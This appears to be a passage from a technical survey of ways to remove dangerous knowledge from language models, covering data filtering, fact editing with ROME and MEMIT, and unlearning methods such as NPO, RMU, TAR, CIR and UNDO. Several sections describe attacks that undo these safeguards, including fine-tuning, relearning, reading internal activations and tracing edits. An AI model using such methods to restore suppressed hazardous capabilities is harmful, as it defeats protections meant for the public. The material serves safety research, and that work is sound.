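Glarou and Jaggi tested whether a developer could make a filtered model harder to retrain. They removed the most medical text from a training set, a fifth of its tokens. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they added one step that made the model worse at predicting some of the removed text. They then fine-tuned each model on medical papers until it predicted such papers as well as an unfiltered model.

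In a model with about 1 billion parameters, an attack took 0.10 million tokens to undo filtering alone, 0.23 million to undo token filtering, and 2.09 million to undo filtering with the extra suppression steps. Suppression reduced general ability only slightly, and its advantage grew with model size. However, the advantage shrank on medical questions, and by the end of a longer attack, the suppressed model did no worse on them than the model with token filtering.

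These figures are far smaller than the 300 million tokens in *Deep Ignorance*, but the two studies measured different things. A model can get better at predicting medical papers partly by picking up their style and vocabulary, which takes far less text than learning enough facts to answer questions. Claims that a method resists training on a certain number of tokens are comparable only when the models, the text and the test are the same.

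### Entanglement

Entanglement makes some text impossible to label well, because the same sentences teach useful and dangerous things. A developer has to either put such text in the forget set and risk losing useful knowledge, or put it in the retain set and risk leaving dangerous knowledge in the model.

In Glarou and Jaggi's largest model, filtering out medical documents raised the loss on correct answers by 1.27 for medical questions, 0.44 for biology questions and 0.03 for general ones. Filtering tokens instead produced larger increases of 3.04 for medicine and 1.01 for biology, but the biology increase was still about a third of the medical one. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* found a better separation with token labels, but it measured this by how well models predicted research papers.

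Keeping the text also has a drawback, because a model can learn part of the target from permitted data. Maiwald and colleagues fine-tuned their most strictly filtered large model, which had not been trained on any viral proteins, on laboratory measurements of non-viral proteins. Its correlation on viral mutations rose from 0.141 to 0.214, which closed 63% of the gap to the original unfiltered model.

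Even the ideal model knows whatever it can work out from the remaining data, and this limits what any removal method can achieve. A method that pushes a model's score below the ideal model's has either damaged knowledge worth keeping or hidden some of what the model can still infer. If the ideal model's remaining ability is too dangerous, the developer has to widen the forget set and accept a less useful model, because a better algorithm won't help.

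How much this matters depends on the subject. When Maiwald and colleagues removed only some families of viruses, predictions generally got worse for those families and stayed about the same for the others, so a narrow boundary worked. Medicine and biology overlap much more in ordinary text, so results for one subject are a poor guide to another. None of these studies removed the detailed weapons knowledge that worries developers most.

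### One model per run

A developer who wants a second version of a filtered model, or later finds the threshold was too strict, has to train the model again. Each of the 6.9-billion-parameter models in *Deep Ignorance* took about five days to train on 128 high-end processors, and leading commercial models are far larger.

*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* proposes a cheaper method: a developer trains one filtered model for the public, then trains a copy of it for trusted users on the text that was filtered out. The researchers expect this to be reasonably efficient for a developer but still expensive for an attacker. This method produces a separate set of weights for each version, whereas a model with removable modules can offer several versions from one set.

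### When a few missed documents are enough

A filter with 98% recall still misses many documents when the training set is large. The main training set in *Deep Ignorance* had about 410 million documents. If the second classifier correctly labeled 0.94% of them as on target, it caught about 3.9 million documents, and missing another 2% would leave nearly 80,000 in the training data. For comparison, the researchers fine-tuned their models on a collection of 24,453 papers.

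The effect of those missed documents depends on how much a model learns from each one. Shilov and colleagues trained small models on children's stories in English and Spanish and tried to filter out the Spanish. The models' Spanish improved quickly when even a small share of the Spanish stories escaped the filter. Larger models generally learn more from each example, so the same number of missed documents could teach them more. Shilov and colleagues also cite evidence that a small, fixed amount of malicious text can change the behaviour of models of different sizes, though instilling a behaviour in a model is easier than teaching it a science.

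In experiments so far, filtering became more effective as models grew, up to 1.8 billion parameters in the medical experiments and 3 billion in the protein experiments. The researchers who ran the medical experiments warn that the trend could reverse in much larger models, which might learn a dangerous skill from the few examples the filter misses. Nobody has published a test at that scale. The possible reversal is one of the main arguments for gradient routing, which is designed to push knowledge from unlabelled documents into the removable parameters as well.

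## Locating and editing facts in a finished model

Filtering has to happen before training. A developer with a finished model would prefer to find the parameters that store a piece of dangerous knowledge and change only those. Research on single facts between 2020 and 2022 made this look possible. Later work showed that changing a model's answer is much easier than finding everything the model knows about the subject.

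### Neurons as keys and values

Leaving out constant terms, an MLP layer computes

output = f(x · Kᵀ) · V,

where x is the list of numbers for the current token, K and V are matrices of weights, and f is a fixed function that typically turns negative numbers into zero. Each neuron has one row in K and one row in V. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, argued that these rows work like an entry in a lookup table. The row in K is a key, which activates the neuron when the input matches some pattern. The row in V is a value, which the neuron adds to the output in proportion to its activation.

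They tested this on a 16-layer model by sampling 160 of its 65,536 neurons and collecting the 25 training passages that activated each one most strongly. Graduate students found at least one repeated pattern for every neuron. Many neurons in the lower layers responded to passages ending in a particular word, while those in the upper layers more often responded to a subject, such as television shows. In the upper layers, a value's top prediction matched the next word of the passage that most activated its neuron up to 3.5% of the time, compared with 0.0004% for a random guess.

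However, deleting one neuron would rarely delete one fact. A typical input activated between 10% and 50% of a layer's 4,096 neurons. In at least 68% of cases, the layer's top prediction matched no single neuron's top prediction, so it came from a combination of neurons.

The lookup-table view still has support. *MLPs are Hebbian Memories* (Garcia, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a formula for building, without training, an MLP that stores a chosen set of facts, and reports that those facts can be edited without retraining. This shows that an MLP can store facts in an orderly way, but it doesn't show how closely ordinary training follows the same scheme.

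### Causal tracing

In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) looked for where a model recalls a particular fact. Their method, causal tracing, runs the model three times on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", which the model should complete with "Seattle".

In the first run, the researchers record all of the model's internal numbers. In the second, they add random noise to the numbers for "The Space Needle", so the model can no longer tell what the subject is and usually gets the answer wrong. In the third, they keep the noise but restore the original numbers at one token and one layer. The effect of that position is

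effect = P(right answer, noise with restoration) − P(right answer, noise only).

A large effect means that the restored numbers carry much of the information the model needs to give the answer.

Meng and colleagues ran this test on 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters. Noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. As expected, restoring a single position just before the output helped a lot. More surprisingly, restoring a much earlier position, at the last token of the subject's name in the middle layers, recovered up to 8.7 points. Most of this effect came from the MLP layers. Restoring their contributions recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention.

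From this the researchers proposed that the middle MLP layers retrieve facts about a subject as the model processes the end of the subject's name, and that attention later copies the result to the end of the prompt. They also conjectured that any one of the middle layers could store any fact equally well.

### The ROME update

To test the proposal, Meng and colleagues tried to rewrite a fact by changing one matrix in one middle layer. They called the method Rank-One Model Editing (ROME). They use "key" differently from Geva and colleagues. In ROME, a key is the pattern of activity across all the neurons in a layer when the model reaches the end of the subject's name. The layer's second matrix, W, multiplies this key to produce a value, which is the layer's output.

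An edit has three steps. The researchers first compute the subject's key, k*, by averaging the pattern over many short texts that end with the subject's name. They then search for a value, v*, that would make the model give the new answer without changing its general description of the subject. Finally, they replace W with

Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k*)ᵀ, where Λ = (v* − Wk*) / ((C⁻¹k*)ᵀk*).

The matrix C summarises which keys occur in ordinary text, and the researchers estimated it from a sample of Wikipedia. The edited matrix sends k* exactly to v* and, of all the matrices that do so, has the smallest squared error on the existing associations.

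A small case shows what the formula does. Let keys and values have two numbers each, and let both W and C be the identity matrix, so the layer returns every key unchanged. The edit should make the key (1, 0) produce the value (0, 1). Then Λ = (0, 1) − (1, 0) = (−1, 1), and the new matrix is

Ŵ = [0 0; 1 1],

with the semicolon separating its two rows. It sends (1, 0) to (0, 1), as intended, and still sends (0, 1) to (0, 1). But a third key, (0.6, 0.8), which used to produce (0.6, 0.8), now produces (0, 1.4). Nobody asked for that change. It happened because the third key overlaps with the edited one, so it receives 0.6 of the same shift. If (1, 0) stands for the Space Needle, then (0.6, 0.8) might stand for another Seattle landmark whose location the edit has now disturbed.

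The matrix C is meant to limit this damage, but it can shift the damage to other keys. Suppose the sample of ordinary text contains (1, 0) and (0, 1) once each and (0.6, 0.8) nine times. The same edit then changes the output for the common key only slightly, to about (0.51, 0.89). But the output for (0, 1), which the edit previously left unchanged, becomes about (0.64, 0.36). ROME protects associations that appear often in the sample but can disrupt rarer ones more as a result.

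In practice, a layer has thousands of dimensions instead of two, and a single edit can be fairly clean. Meng and colleagues built a test called CounterFact from 21,919 false statements, such as the claim that the physicist Pierre Curie worked in medicine. The table gives their results for GPT-2 XL. A good edit scores high in all three columns.

| Method | Prefers the new answer | Prefers it when the prompt is reworded | Still prefers the true answer for similar subjects |
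|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 22.2% | 24.7% | 78.1% |
| Fine-tuning one layer | 100% | 87.9% | 40.4% |
| Fine-tuning with a limit on weight changes | 99.1% | 48.7% | 70.3% |
| ROME | 100% | 96.4% | 75.4% |

ROME also worked best at about the same middle layers and at the same token that causal tracing had identified. The researchers took this as evidence that they understood where and how the model stored its facts.

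"Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT" presents ROME as a research tool. Each edit works in only one direction, a limit that matters a lot for removal. The model stores "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" separately from "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle", so changing both takes two edits.

### From one edit to ten thousand

ROME changes one fact at a time. The follow-up method, MEMIT, stores many new facts together and spreads each one over several layers. Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, traced facts in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, and chose layers 3 to 8. For each layer, MEMIT adds

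Δ = R K₁ᵀ (C₀ + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹

to the matrix, where K₁ contains the keys of the new facts, R is the gap between the values those keys should produce and the ones they produce now, and C₀ represents the associations to keep.

ROME makes the edited key produce exactly the new value, while MEMIT balances the new associations against the old ones. With C₀ as the identity matrix, the toy edit would move (1, 0) only halfway to its target, to (0.5, 0.5). Giving C₀ more weight protects the old associations more but stores the new ones less completely. MEMIT processes the layers in order. Layer 3 closes a sixth of the remaining gap, layer 4 closes a fifth of what is left, and so on to layer 8.

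The researchers tested MEMIT by inserting 10,000 facts into GPT-J. The model gave the desired answer 26.4% of the time before the edits and 96.7% of the time afterward. On reworded questions, the edited model did so 89.7% of the time. Accuracy on unrelated facts fell only from 27.0% to 26.6%, whereas applying ROME 10,000 times in a row reduced it to 0.9%.

The test added correct information that the model mostly lacked. Adding a fact is different from removing one, so although these results seemed to show that a developer could rewrite a model's memory in bulk, they may not apply to removing knowledge. The unrelated facts, like MMLU, were also a lenient check for damage, because a random sample seldom includes closely related subjects.

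Accumulated edits damage neighbouring facts. *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) put 2,000 CounterFact edits into GPT-J one after another and found that, with both ROME and MEMIT, the edits increasingly affected other facts stored in the model. ROME lost almost three times as many of the earlier edits as MEMIT.

### Does it help to know where a fact is?

If causal tracing finds where a model stores a fact, editing there should work better than editing elsewhere. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested this separately for each of 652 facts that GPT-J knew. Earlier work had compared averages over many facts, which could hide mismatches between tracing and editing results for individual facts.

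Tracing located many facts outside the layers that ROME and MEMIT normally edit, yet editing those layers still worked. At layer 6, ROME's default, the correlation between the tracing effect and the success of the edit was −0.13, so edits tended to work slightly worse where the tracing effect was stronger. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing result for each fact raised this to 94.8%.

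Part of the reason may be that ROME achieved more than 96% of the possible improvement at every layer tested except the last, which left little variation for tracing to explain. But Hase and colleagues also tried MEMIT, two kinds of fine-tuning and several other editing goals, and tracing never explained more than an additional 3.2% of the variation. In the test closest to removing dangerous knowledge, the goal was to erase a fact by lowering the probability of the true answer, and tracing hardly helped there either.

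They suggest that a model builds up information about a subject over many layers, so a strong enough change in one layer can override what the others contribute. This fits the earlier conjecture that any middle layer could store any fact. It also means that a successful edit is poor evidence of where the model stored the fact before the edit.

An override may be good enough to correct an outdated fact, but it may only suppress a dangerous one rather than remove it, because the original information can remain in unedited layers.

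### Getting an edited fact back

*Mechanistic Unlearning* (Guo, Syed and colleagues, 2024) reports that in 2023 Patil and colleagues recovered the correct answers to edited facts, both by rewording the prompt and by reading the model's internal numbers between layers. An attacker needs only a prompt for the first method but needs access to the weights for the second.

An edit can also leave clues about what it changed. ROME adds a matrix that is one column of numbers multiplied by one row, which ordinary training would be unlikely to produce. *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) explains how this pattern can help identify the edited layer, and how the edited matrix can reveal the relation that was changed, such as a person's profession. If a developer had used ROME to hide a list of dangerous facts in an open-weight model, the edits could help an attacker work out what was on the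 list.

Some of the knowledge may also be outside the MLP layers. In *Don't Forget Your Embeddings*, Suslik, Shafran and Geva (2026) suspect that erased knowledge often returns partly because existing methods overlook the embedding layer, which turns each token into its first list of numbers.

### Editing the lookup step

Guo and colleagues agreed that causal tracing is a poor guide for editing, but they argued that other ways of localising facts could still help. Causal tracing measures each component's effect on the final answer, so it can favour components that put the answer into words over those that look up the fact. Changing the components that word the answer leaves the fact in the model, where a different kind of question may still bring it out.

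Their alternative, mechanistic unlearning, targets the lookup step. They tested it on facts about which sports athletes play, using three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. To find the right layers, they trained simple probes to identify an athlete's sport from the model's internal numbers. In the layers where the probes' accuracy rose quickly, the model was apparently adding the sport to its representation of the athlete. They then fine-tuned only the MLPs in those layers, training the model to give a wrong sport for 16 or 64 chosen athletes and to keep its other facts and general ability.

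Every approach could change the answer to the original prompt, but only the lookup edits carried over well when the researchers turned the prompt into a multiple-choice question. They beat the other localisation methods by more than 40% in how often the model chose the new sport.

The researchers also ran Deeb and Roger's relearning test, retraining the models on half of the chosen athletes and testing them on the other half. Retraining recovered up to 63% of the forgotten information after edits guided by causal tracing, compared with about 20% after edits to the lookup layers. In models edited with causal tracing, a probe on the early layers could still identify the original sport almost every time, while the lookup edits left the least trace of it.

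So localisation can make an edit harder to undo if it finds where the model retrieves the fact. The evidence is narrow, though, because the relearning comparison distinguished the methods on only one of the tasks. On CounterFact, none of the edited models relearned anything useful, so the methods couldn't be compared. Even with the best edits, about a fifth of the information returned.

Finding the lookup layers also took manual analysis. The probes worked because there were only three possible sports. CounterFact has too many possible answers for probes, so the researchers had to trace which MLPs fed information to the components that output the answer. A developer would face the same difficulty with virology, where most questions have no short list of possible answers.

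### Readable neurons, distributed facts

The experiments above mostly edited whole layers or matrices. Many researchers had given up on dividing models more finely because single neurons often respond to several unrelated things. The usual explanation, called superposition, is that a model represents more concepts than it has neurons, so concepts have to share neurons.

Several studies challenged this view in late 2026. Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, proposed that most neurons in modern models are understandable. A companion paper by Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, gave measurements for one 35-billion-parameter model. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations at each step raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. The researchers also used AI agents to write a short description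 of each neuron studied. Given a description, another model could distinguish with 95% accuracy between passages where the neuron fires and random text.

Even if each step depends on a small share of the neurons, cutting out a piece of knowledge may not be easy, because a small share of a large model is still a lot of neurons. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) repeated the measurement on 23 open models, allowing the same 2.9% rise in loss. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed for each token fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed grew about twentyfold. These figures are also for one token at a time, and a whole subject involves many different tokens, each of which can use a different set of neurons.

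In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026), working in Anthropic's fellowship programme, studied how many neurons a single fact depends on, which is the question that matters most for removal. They looked at both what activates each neuron and what it adds to the model's output. They tested their interpretations by switching neurons off or moving their outputs to other layers.

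Individual neurons were easier to interpret than earlier work had suggested. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases, and its output kept roughly the same meaning across most layers. But the model still recalled each fact through several paths, and making it get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons. Those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact, so a researcher can often see what they contribute but still be unable to remove the fact by deleting just one or two.

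One of their examples shows why deleting more neurons is risky. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the same neuron adds "John" when the model names the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and when it names the author of the fourth Gospel. Even a readable neuron with a single clear output can be shared by many subjects, and deleting this one to weaken the model's knowledge of hacking tools would probably weaken its knowledge of the Bible too. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) applies the same tools to models that have already gone through unlearning, where most methods appear to hide the knowledge instead of removing it.

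### One fact and a whole field

Editing methods need a list of facts, each with a subject, a relation and an answer. That suits updates such as changing the name of a company's chief executive. Knowledge of virology doesn't come as such a list. Much of what makes it dangerous is knowing how to carry out a procedure, recognise a mistake or combine several results, and the editing experiments tested none of this. Meng and colleagues did not study logical, spatial or numerical knowledge, and Hase and colleagues warned that their results came from short prompts about basic facts. A complete list of dangerous facts would also be very useful to an attacker.

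Of the tests in these studies, one by Guo and colleagues comes closest to removing a whole subject. They edited the model's answer for every athlete who played one sport, changing it to golf. The advantage of editing the lookup layers mostly disappeared, and most ways of choosing which parameters to edit performed about equally well, with the lookup layers slightly ahead on multiple-choice questions. The relearning test was also uninformative, because a model that relearns "basketball" for half the players can reasonably guess it for the rest. Athletes' sports are also far simpler than a science, since every fact in the set has the same form and the same answer.

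Spillover also gets worse as the target grows. Editing one fact disturbs others with overlapping keys, and a field contains thousands of facts whose keys probably overlap with each other and with those of neighbouring fields. Edits are safest on isolated facts, so a subject like virology is a poor target.

An ordinary model therefore has no known part that a developer could cut out to remove a field of knowledge. Some layers matter more than others for recalling facts, and people can interpret what many neurons contribute, but any one fact depends on many of these layers and neurons, and so do other facts. Better tools for interpreting neurons may show more precisely where facts are stored without removing this overlap, which was already there when training finished. A developer who can't retrain from scratch has to change the model more broadly, using examples of the whole subject instead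 of a list of facts.

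## Unlearning by further training

To make a finished model unlearn a subject, the developer fine-tunes it until it does badly on the forget set and about as well as before on everything else. Making a model do badly is easy, so the main difficulties are limiting the damage to its other abilities and stopping the knowledge from coming back.

### Gradient ascent

The simplest method is to run training backwards. Gradient ascent raises the model's loss on the forget set by minimising

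L_GA = E[log π(y | x)],

where π(y | x) is the probability that the model gives to the forget-set text y when it follows the text x, and E is the average over the forget set. Jang, Yoon and colleagues (2022), in *Knowledge Unlearning for Mitigating Privacy Risks in Language Models*, used this to make models forget particular passages. They reported little or no damage to the general ability of larger models.

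Gradient ascent often badly damages a model's other abilities. *Negative Preference Optimization* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) found that performance on other tasks could quickly drop to zero, after which the model wrote gibberish. The paper attributes this to the lack of a stopping point. In ordinary training, the push on the right answer's score is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the answer's probability, so the push fades as the model learns. Gradient ascent applies the same push in the opposite direction. Since 1 − p is 0.1 when p is 90% and 0.99 when p is 1%, it pushes hardest on text the model has already forgotten. Other subjects rely on the same weights, so the model gets worse at those too.

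A common repair, gradient difference, adds ordinary training on the retain set:

L_GD = −L_forget + L_retain.

Here L_forget and L_retain are the model's usual prediction losses on the forget and retain sets. The objective now penalizes worse predictions on the retain set, but the forget term still has no lower limit.

### Negative preference optimisation

Zhang and colleagues changed the forget term itself. They started from a method that trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers, and kept only the worse ones. Negative preference optimisation (NPO) minimises

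L_NPO = (2/β) E[log(1 + r^β)], where r = π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x).

The ratio r compares the model's current probability for a forget-set text with the probability π_ref that it gave before unlearning. The positive number β controls how soon training eases off. The resulting gradient is the one from gradient ascent multiplied by

w = 2r^β / (1 + r^β).

At the start, r is 1, so w is also 1 and the two methods make equally strong updates. With β = 1, w falls to only 0.02 once the text has become a hundred times less likely, so further training on that text has little effect. As β approaches zero, NPO becomes gradient ascent. Zhang and colleagues prove, under simplifying assumptions, that NPO moves towards collapse exponentially more slowly than gradient ascent.

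Negative preference optimization (NPO) was tested on TOFU, a set of biographies of 200 fictitious authors. Earlier methods struggled to make a model forget 10% of this material, while NPO gave reasonable results even for 50%. But virology learned during pretraining is harder to remove than these biographies, which the model had learned in a recent round of fine-tuning and which had few connections to the rest of what it had learned.

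### RMU

Li and colleagues published a different kind of method together with the WMDP benchmark. Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU) acts on the model's activations partway through the network instead of its output probabilities. It minimises

L = E_f[(1/n_f) Σ_t ‖M_updated(t) − c·u‖²] + α E_r[(1/n_r) Σ_t ‖M_updated(t) − M_frozen(t)‖²].

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| M_updated(t) | Activations for token t at one chosen layer of the model in training |
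| M_frozen(t) | Activations for the same token and layer in an unchanged copy of the original model |
| u | A random direction of length 1, drawn once and then fixed |
| c | How far along u the forget-set activations should go |
| E_f, E_r | Averages over texts in the forget set and the retain set |
| n_f, n_r | Number of tokens in the forget text and the retain text |
| Σ_t | Sum over the tokens of the text |
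| ‖…‖² | Squared distance between two lists of numbers |
| α | Weight given to protecting the retain set |

The first term pushes all forget-set activations to one meaningless point, and the second keeps retain-set activations where they were. Suppose each activation has only two numbers, u is (0.6, 0.8) and c is 20, so the target point cu is (12, 16). If texts about two different viruses start with activations of (3, 1) and (1, 4), training moves both towards (12, 16), and the later layers can no longer distinguish the viruses.

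*On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning* (Dang, Pham and colleagues, 2024) shows that RMU makes the scores that later layers give to possible next tokens more random, and the model produces wrong or nonsensical answers. The paper also shows that the first term fails to converge when the layer's activations are already larger than c. This makes RMU weaker in the middle and later layers, so the paper proposes a variant that adjusts c to the size of the activations.

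Li and colleagues needed to update only three layers. On Yi-34B, a model with 34 billion parameters, RMU cut accuracy on WMDP biology from 75.3% to 30.7% and on WMDP cybersecurity from 49.7% to 29.0%, while MMLU accuracy fell from 72.6% to 70.6%. LLMU, a method that includes gradient ascent, did far worse on a smaller model. It lowered biology accuracy only from 63.7% to 59.5% and reduced the model's conversation score from 7.33 to 1.00.

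Li and colleagues used general Wikipedia text as the retain set because text closer to the target tended to reteach the model the forgotten material. This choice gives RMU little information about where virology ends and harmless biology begins. They did not apply RMU to chemistry because they were unsure that the safety benefit would justify the loss of useful knowledge.

RMU can also make a model fail on harmless questions. *Improving the Robustness of Representation Misdirection for Large Language Model Unlearning* (2025) reports that one word from the forget set in an otherwise ordinary query can disrupt the model. The effect resembles a backdoor, a hidden trigger that an attacker plants in a model during training.

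Even so, RMU and NPO remain standard baselines. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (November 2026) compares a new method with both and reports that it scores lower on WMDP and higher on MMLU than either.

### Training against simulated attackers

Low scores after unlearning may not last. In *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (Jin, Ma and colleagues, 2026), ordinary fine-tuning after RMU raised a model's WMDP biology accuracy from 44.1% back to 78.3%.

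Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, tried to prevent this by including the attack in the training. Their method, Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR), begins with a model that has already gone through a simpler kind of unlearning. At each of 750 steps, it fine-tunes temporary copies of the model as an attacker might, for up to 64 steps. It then works out which change would have made the attacked copies less useful to the attacker and applies that change to the original. The full objective is

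minimise λ_TR E[L_TR(attack(θ))] + λ_retain L_retain(θ),

where θ is the model's weights, attack(θ) is the weights after a simulated attack, and E averages over different attacks. L_TR is low when the attacked model does badly on the forget set, L_retain is low when the unattacked model keeps its other abilities, and the two λ values set the balance.

The choice of L_TR mattered a lot. When the researchers rewarded a high prediction loss after the attack, the model learned to sharply raise the attacker's loss for the first few steps, but the attacker then recovered quickly. When they rewarded uncertain predictions instead, the model eventually learned to hold the attacker back throughout the simulated attack.

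They tested Llama-3-8B-Instruct against up to 26 fine-tuning attacks, most of them 500 steps long. The table gives WMDP accuracy, and the values in the "after" columns are averages over the attacks.

| Subject | Original model | RMU | RMU after attacks | TAR | TAR after attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity | 70.5% | 31.2% | 64.9% | 28.1% | 35.2% |
| Chemistry | 47.8% | 27.5% | 46.0% | 28.4% | 27.1% |
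| Cybersecurity | 46.4% | 29.5% | 42.2% | 23.6% | 28.6% |

TAR kept most of its effect where RMU lost nearly all of it, but TAR lowered accuracy on other subjects by 10.6 points on average, compared with about 1 point for RMU. Average results also overstate how well the defence works, because a real attacker can try many attacks and keep the one that works best. Tamirisa and colleagues found that TAR was weaker against some learning rates not used in its training and against parameter-efficient fine-tuning, which trains only a small number of weights.

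### Changing only what is specific to the target

*Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning* (Sondej and Yang, 2025) argues that methods like these fail because they damage general knowledge. For example, a model can become less likely to complete "The capital of France is" with "Paris" by forgetting the fact or by forgetting what a capital is. In the paper's test, the update for unlearning this fact was 84% similar to the one for unlearning that Madrid is the capital of Spain. An attacker can then repair the shared knowledge by training on almost any related text, which also restores the "forgotten" fact.

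They support this with 50 unlearning runs, each followed by the same fine-tuning attack. The attack could undo only the forgetting that happened after the model's loss on the retain set had risen by 0.1%. They found the 0.1% threshold by trial and error on these runs, so it may not carry over to other models.

Their method, CIR, removes the shared part before each update. The change to a layer's weights is a product of the activations entering the layer and the gradients returning to it. Suppose the activations are (10, 1, 0) for the Paris fact and (10, 0, 1) for the Madrid fact. The first number, which might represent "a question about a capital", dominates both. An update computed from the Paris activations changes the layer's output for Madrid 99% as much as for Paris (100/101). Setting the shared first number to zero gives (0, 1, 0), and an update computed from these activations doesn't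 change the output for Madrid.

In a real model, CIR uses statistics to find the most common directions in the activations and gradients. It removes the average and a few dozen of these directions, then computes the update from what is left. Sondej and Yang combined CIR with a loss that makes the outputs of selected MLP layers on forget-set text stop resembling the original outputs.

CIR was tested on Llama-3.1-8B by removing 112 biology facts and 165 cybersecurity facts from WMDP, then running Deeb and Roger's relearning test. After the test's fine-tuning, CIR had reduced biology accuracy 80 times as much as the best older method, and cybersecurity accuracy 30 times as much. It raised the loss on general text by only 0.1%, while the older methods were allowed to raise it by up to 3%. The ratios are large partly because the older methods had almost no lasting effect. Accuracy can't fall by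 more than 100 percentage points, so the 80-fold ratio means the best older method lowered biology accuracy by at most 1.25 points.

CIR also had an easier task than RMU. Sondej and Yang generated the forget set from the test questions, with three short sentences for each fact, whereas Li and colleagues used papers about the subject and assumed no access to the questions. Covering all of dangerous biology would take orders of magnitude more facts, and Sondej and Yang note that it would take many experts to write them down. A model may also have to be trained to forget the same fact in several languages. In a smaller model, the update for the English sentence about Paris was only 16% similar to the update for its Russian translation and 4% similar to the one for its Portuguese translation.

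Ashuach, Arad and colleagues (2026), in *CRISP*, are selective in another way. They use sparse autoencoders, small networks that rewrite a model's activations as a long list of features, most of them zero for any given token. CRISP picks the features that are active more often and much more strongly on the forget set than on the retain set. It then fine-tunes the model with three goals:

- make the chosen features less active on the forget set
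- keep the activations on the retain set close to the original ones
- keep the model's writing coherent on topics near the target.

On Llama-3.1-8B, CRISP lowered WMDP biology accuracy from 68.3% to 30.9%, slightly further than RMU's 34.5%. Its advantage was larger in preserving related knowledge. Accuracy on high-school and college biology fell from 76.8% to 74.1% with CRISP and to 67.8% with RMU. When given a harmless opening about how viruses replicate, the RMU model produced a string of disconnected small words, while the CRISP model continued it sensibly. CRISP still reduced the model's fluency score from 1.24 to 0.77 out of 2, and its lead over RMU was smaller in cybersecurity.

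Ashuach and colleagues call CRISP persistent because it changes the weights, unlike methods that switch features off while the model runs. Its scores don't show whether it resists relearning. CRISP trains the model to suppress the features on dangerous text but preserve its activations on harmless text, so much of what the model uses to compute those features probably remains.

### Why the knowledge comes back

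Pretraining builds an ability over billions of tokens. Unlearning usually changes the weights much less, so they stay close to values at which the model had the ability. A little fine-tuning can move them back.

The best evidence comes from Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025). In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, they tested whether unlearning would last if it looked perfect from the model's outputs. They trained one model with 100 million parameters on a billion tokens of English and a billion of Korean, and another on the English alone. The English-only model represented the ideal result of removing Korean. They then trained the bilingual model to copy the English-only model's output probabilities on both languages until the two gave almost identical predictions.

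When fine-tuned on Korean, the formerly bilingual model relearned it much faster than the English-only model learned it. The same thing happened in an arithmetic test, where the aim was to remove multiplication and division but keep addition and subtraction. A third model, which started from random weights and was trained to copy the same outputs, learned Korean about as slowly as the English-only model. Before fine-tuning, its predictions matched those of the other two, but unlike the formerly bilingual model, it had never learned Korean.

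### Copying the behaviour into new weights

Training one model to reproduce another's output probabilities is called distillation, and companies already use it to make smaller models that cost less to run. The result with random weights suggested a practical method. A developer first applies ordinary unlearning, which suppresses the knowledge in the model's outputs without removing it, and then distils that model into a new one. The new model learns only from the old one's outputs, so it has no access to the suppressed knowledge.

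Lee and colleagues tried distillation after unlearning with gradient difference, RMU and a method that makes predictions on the forget set as uncertain as possible. It slowed relearning in every case, sometimes nearly to the rate of a model trained on filtered data. But it can't repair poor unlearning. In the arithmetic test, RMU had already cut accuracy on addition and subtraction to 62%, compared with 80% for the uncertainty method, and distillation worked less well after RMU.

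Training a new model from random weights is expensive, so they also tried damaging the unlearned model and repairing it. Their method, UNDO, sets the weights to

θ_perturbed = (1 − α)θ_suppressed + αβN,

where θ_suppressed is the weights after unlearning, N is random noise, α is the amount of damage and β is the strength of the noise. (This α has nothing to do with the one in RMU.) With α = 0.6 and β = 0.1, a weight of 0.50 and a noise value of 0.20 give 0.4 × 0.50 + 0.06 × 0.20 = 0.212. Most of the damage comes from shrinking the weights, and the strength of the noise made little difference in most tests. The damaged model then learns from the unlearned one until it has recovered at least 95% of its performance on the retain set, or has gone once through the pretraining data.

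More damage made relearning slower but the repair longer. At its strongest setting, UNDO was as robust as retraining on perfectly filtered data and used 60% to 80% as much computing power, which would still be very expensive for a leading commercial model. It saved more on labelling, because it needed labels for only 0.01% of the pretraining data. A company that already plans to distil a model can add the unlearning step at little extra cost.

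The results on WMDP were less clear. UNDO made the knowledge harder to relearn in Gemma-2-2B, but the model's MMLU score fell by 4.88% on average, and other methods had a similar trade-off. Lee and colleagues suspect that they repaired the model too little, because they distilled on only 0.015% as much text as the original pretraining used.

One of the researchers has since gone further and suggested that robust unlearning may be impossible without a lot of compute. In this view, the weights behind one ability also support many others, so removing it means rebuilding much of the network, which takes a corresponding amount of compute. Robust unlearning requires enough damage to the network, but that damage doesn't guarantee that the knowledge is gone, so the developer still has to test how easily the model relearns it.

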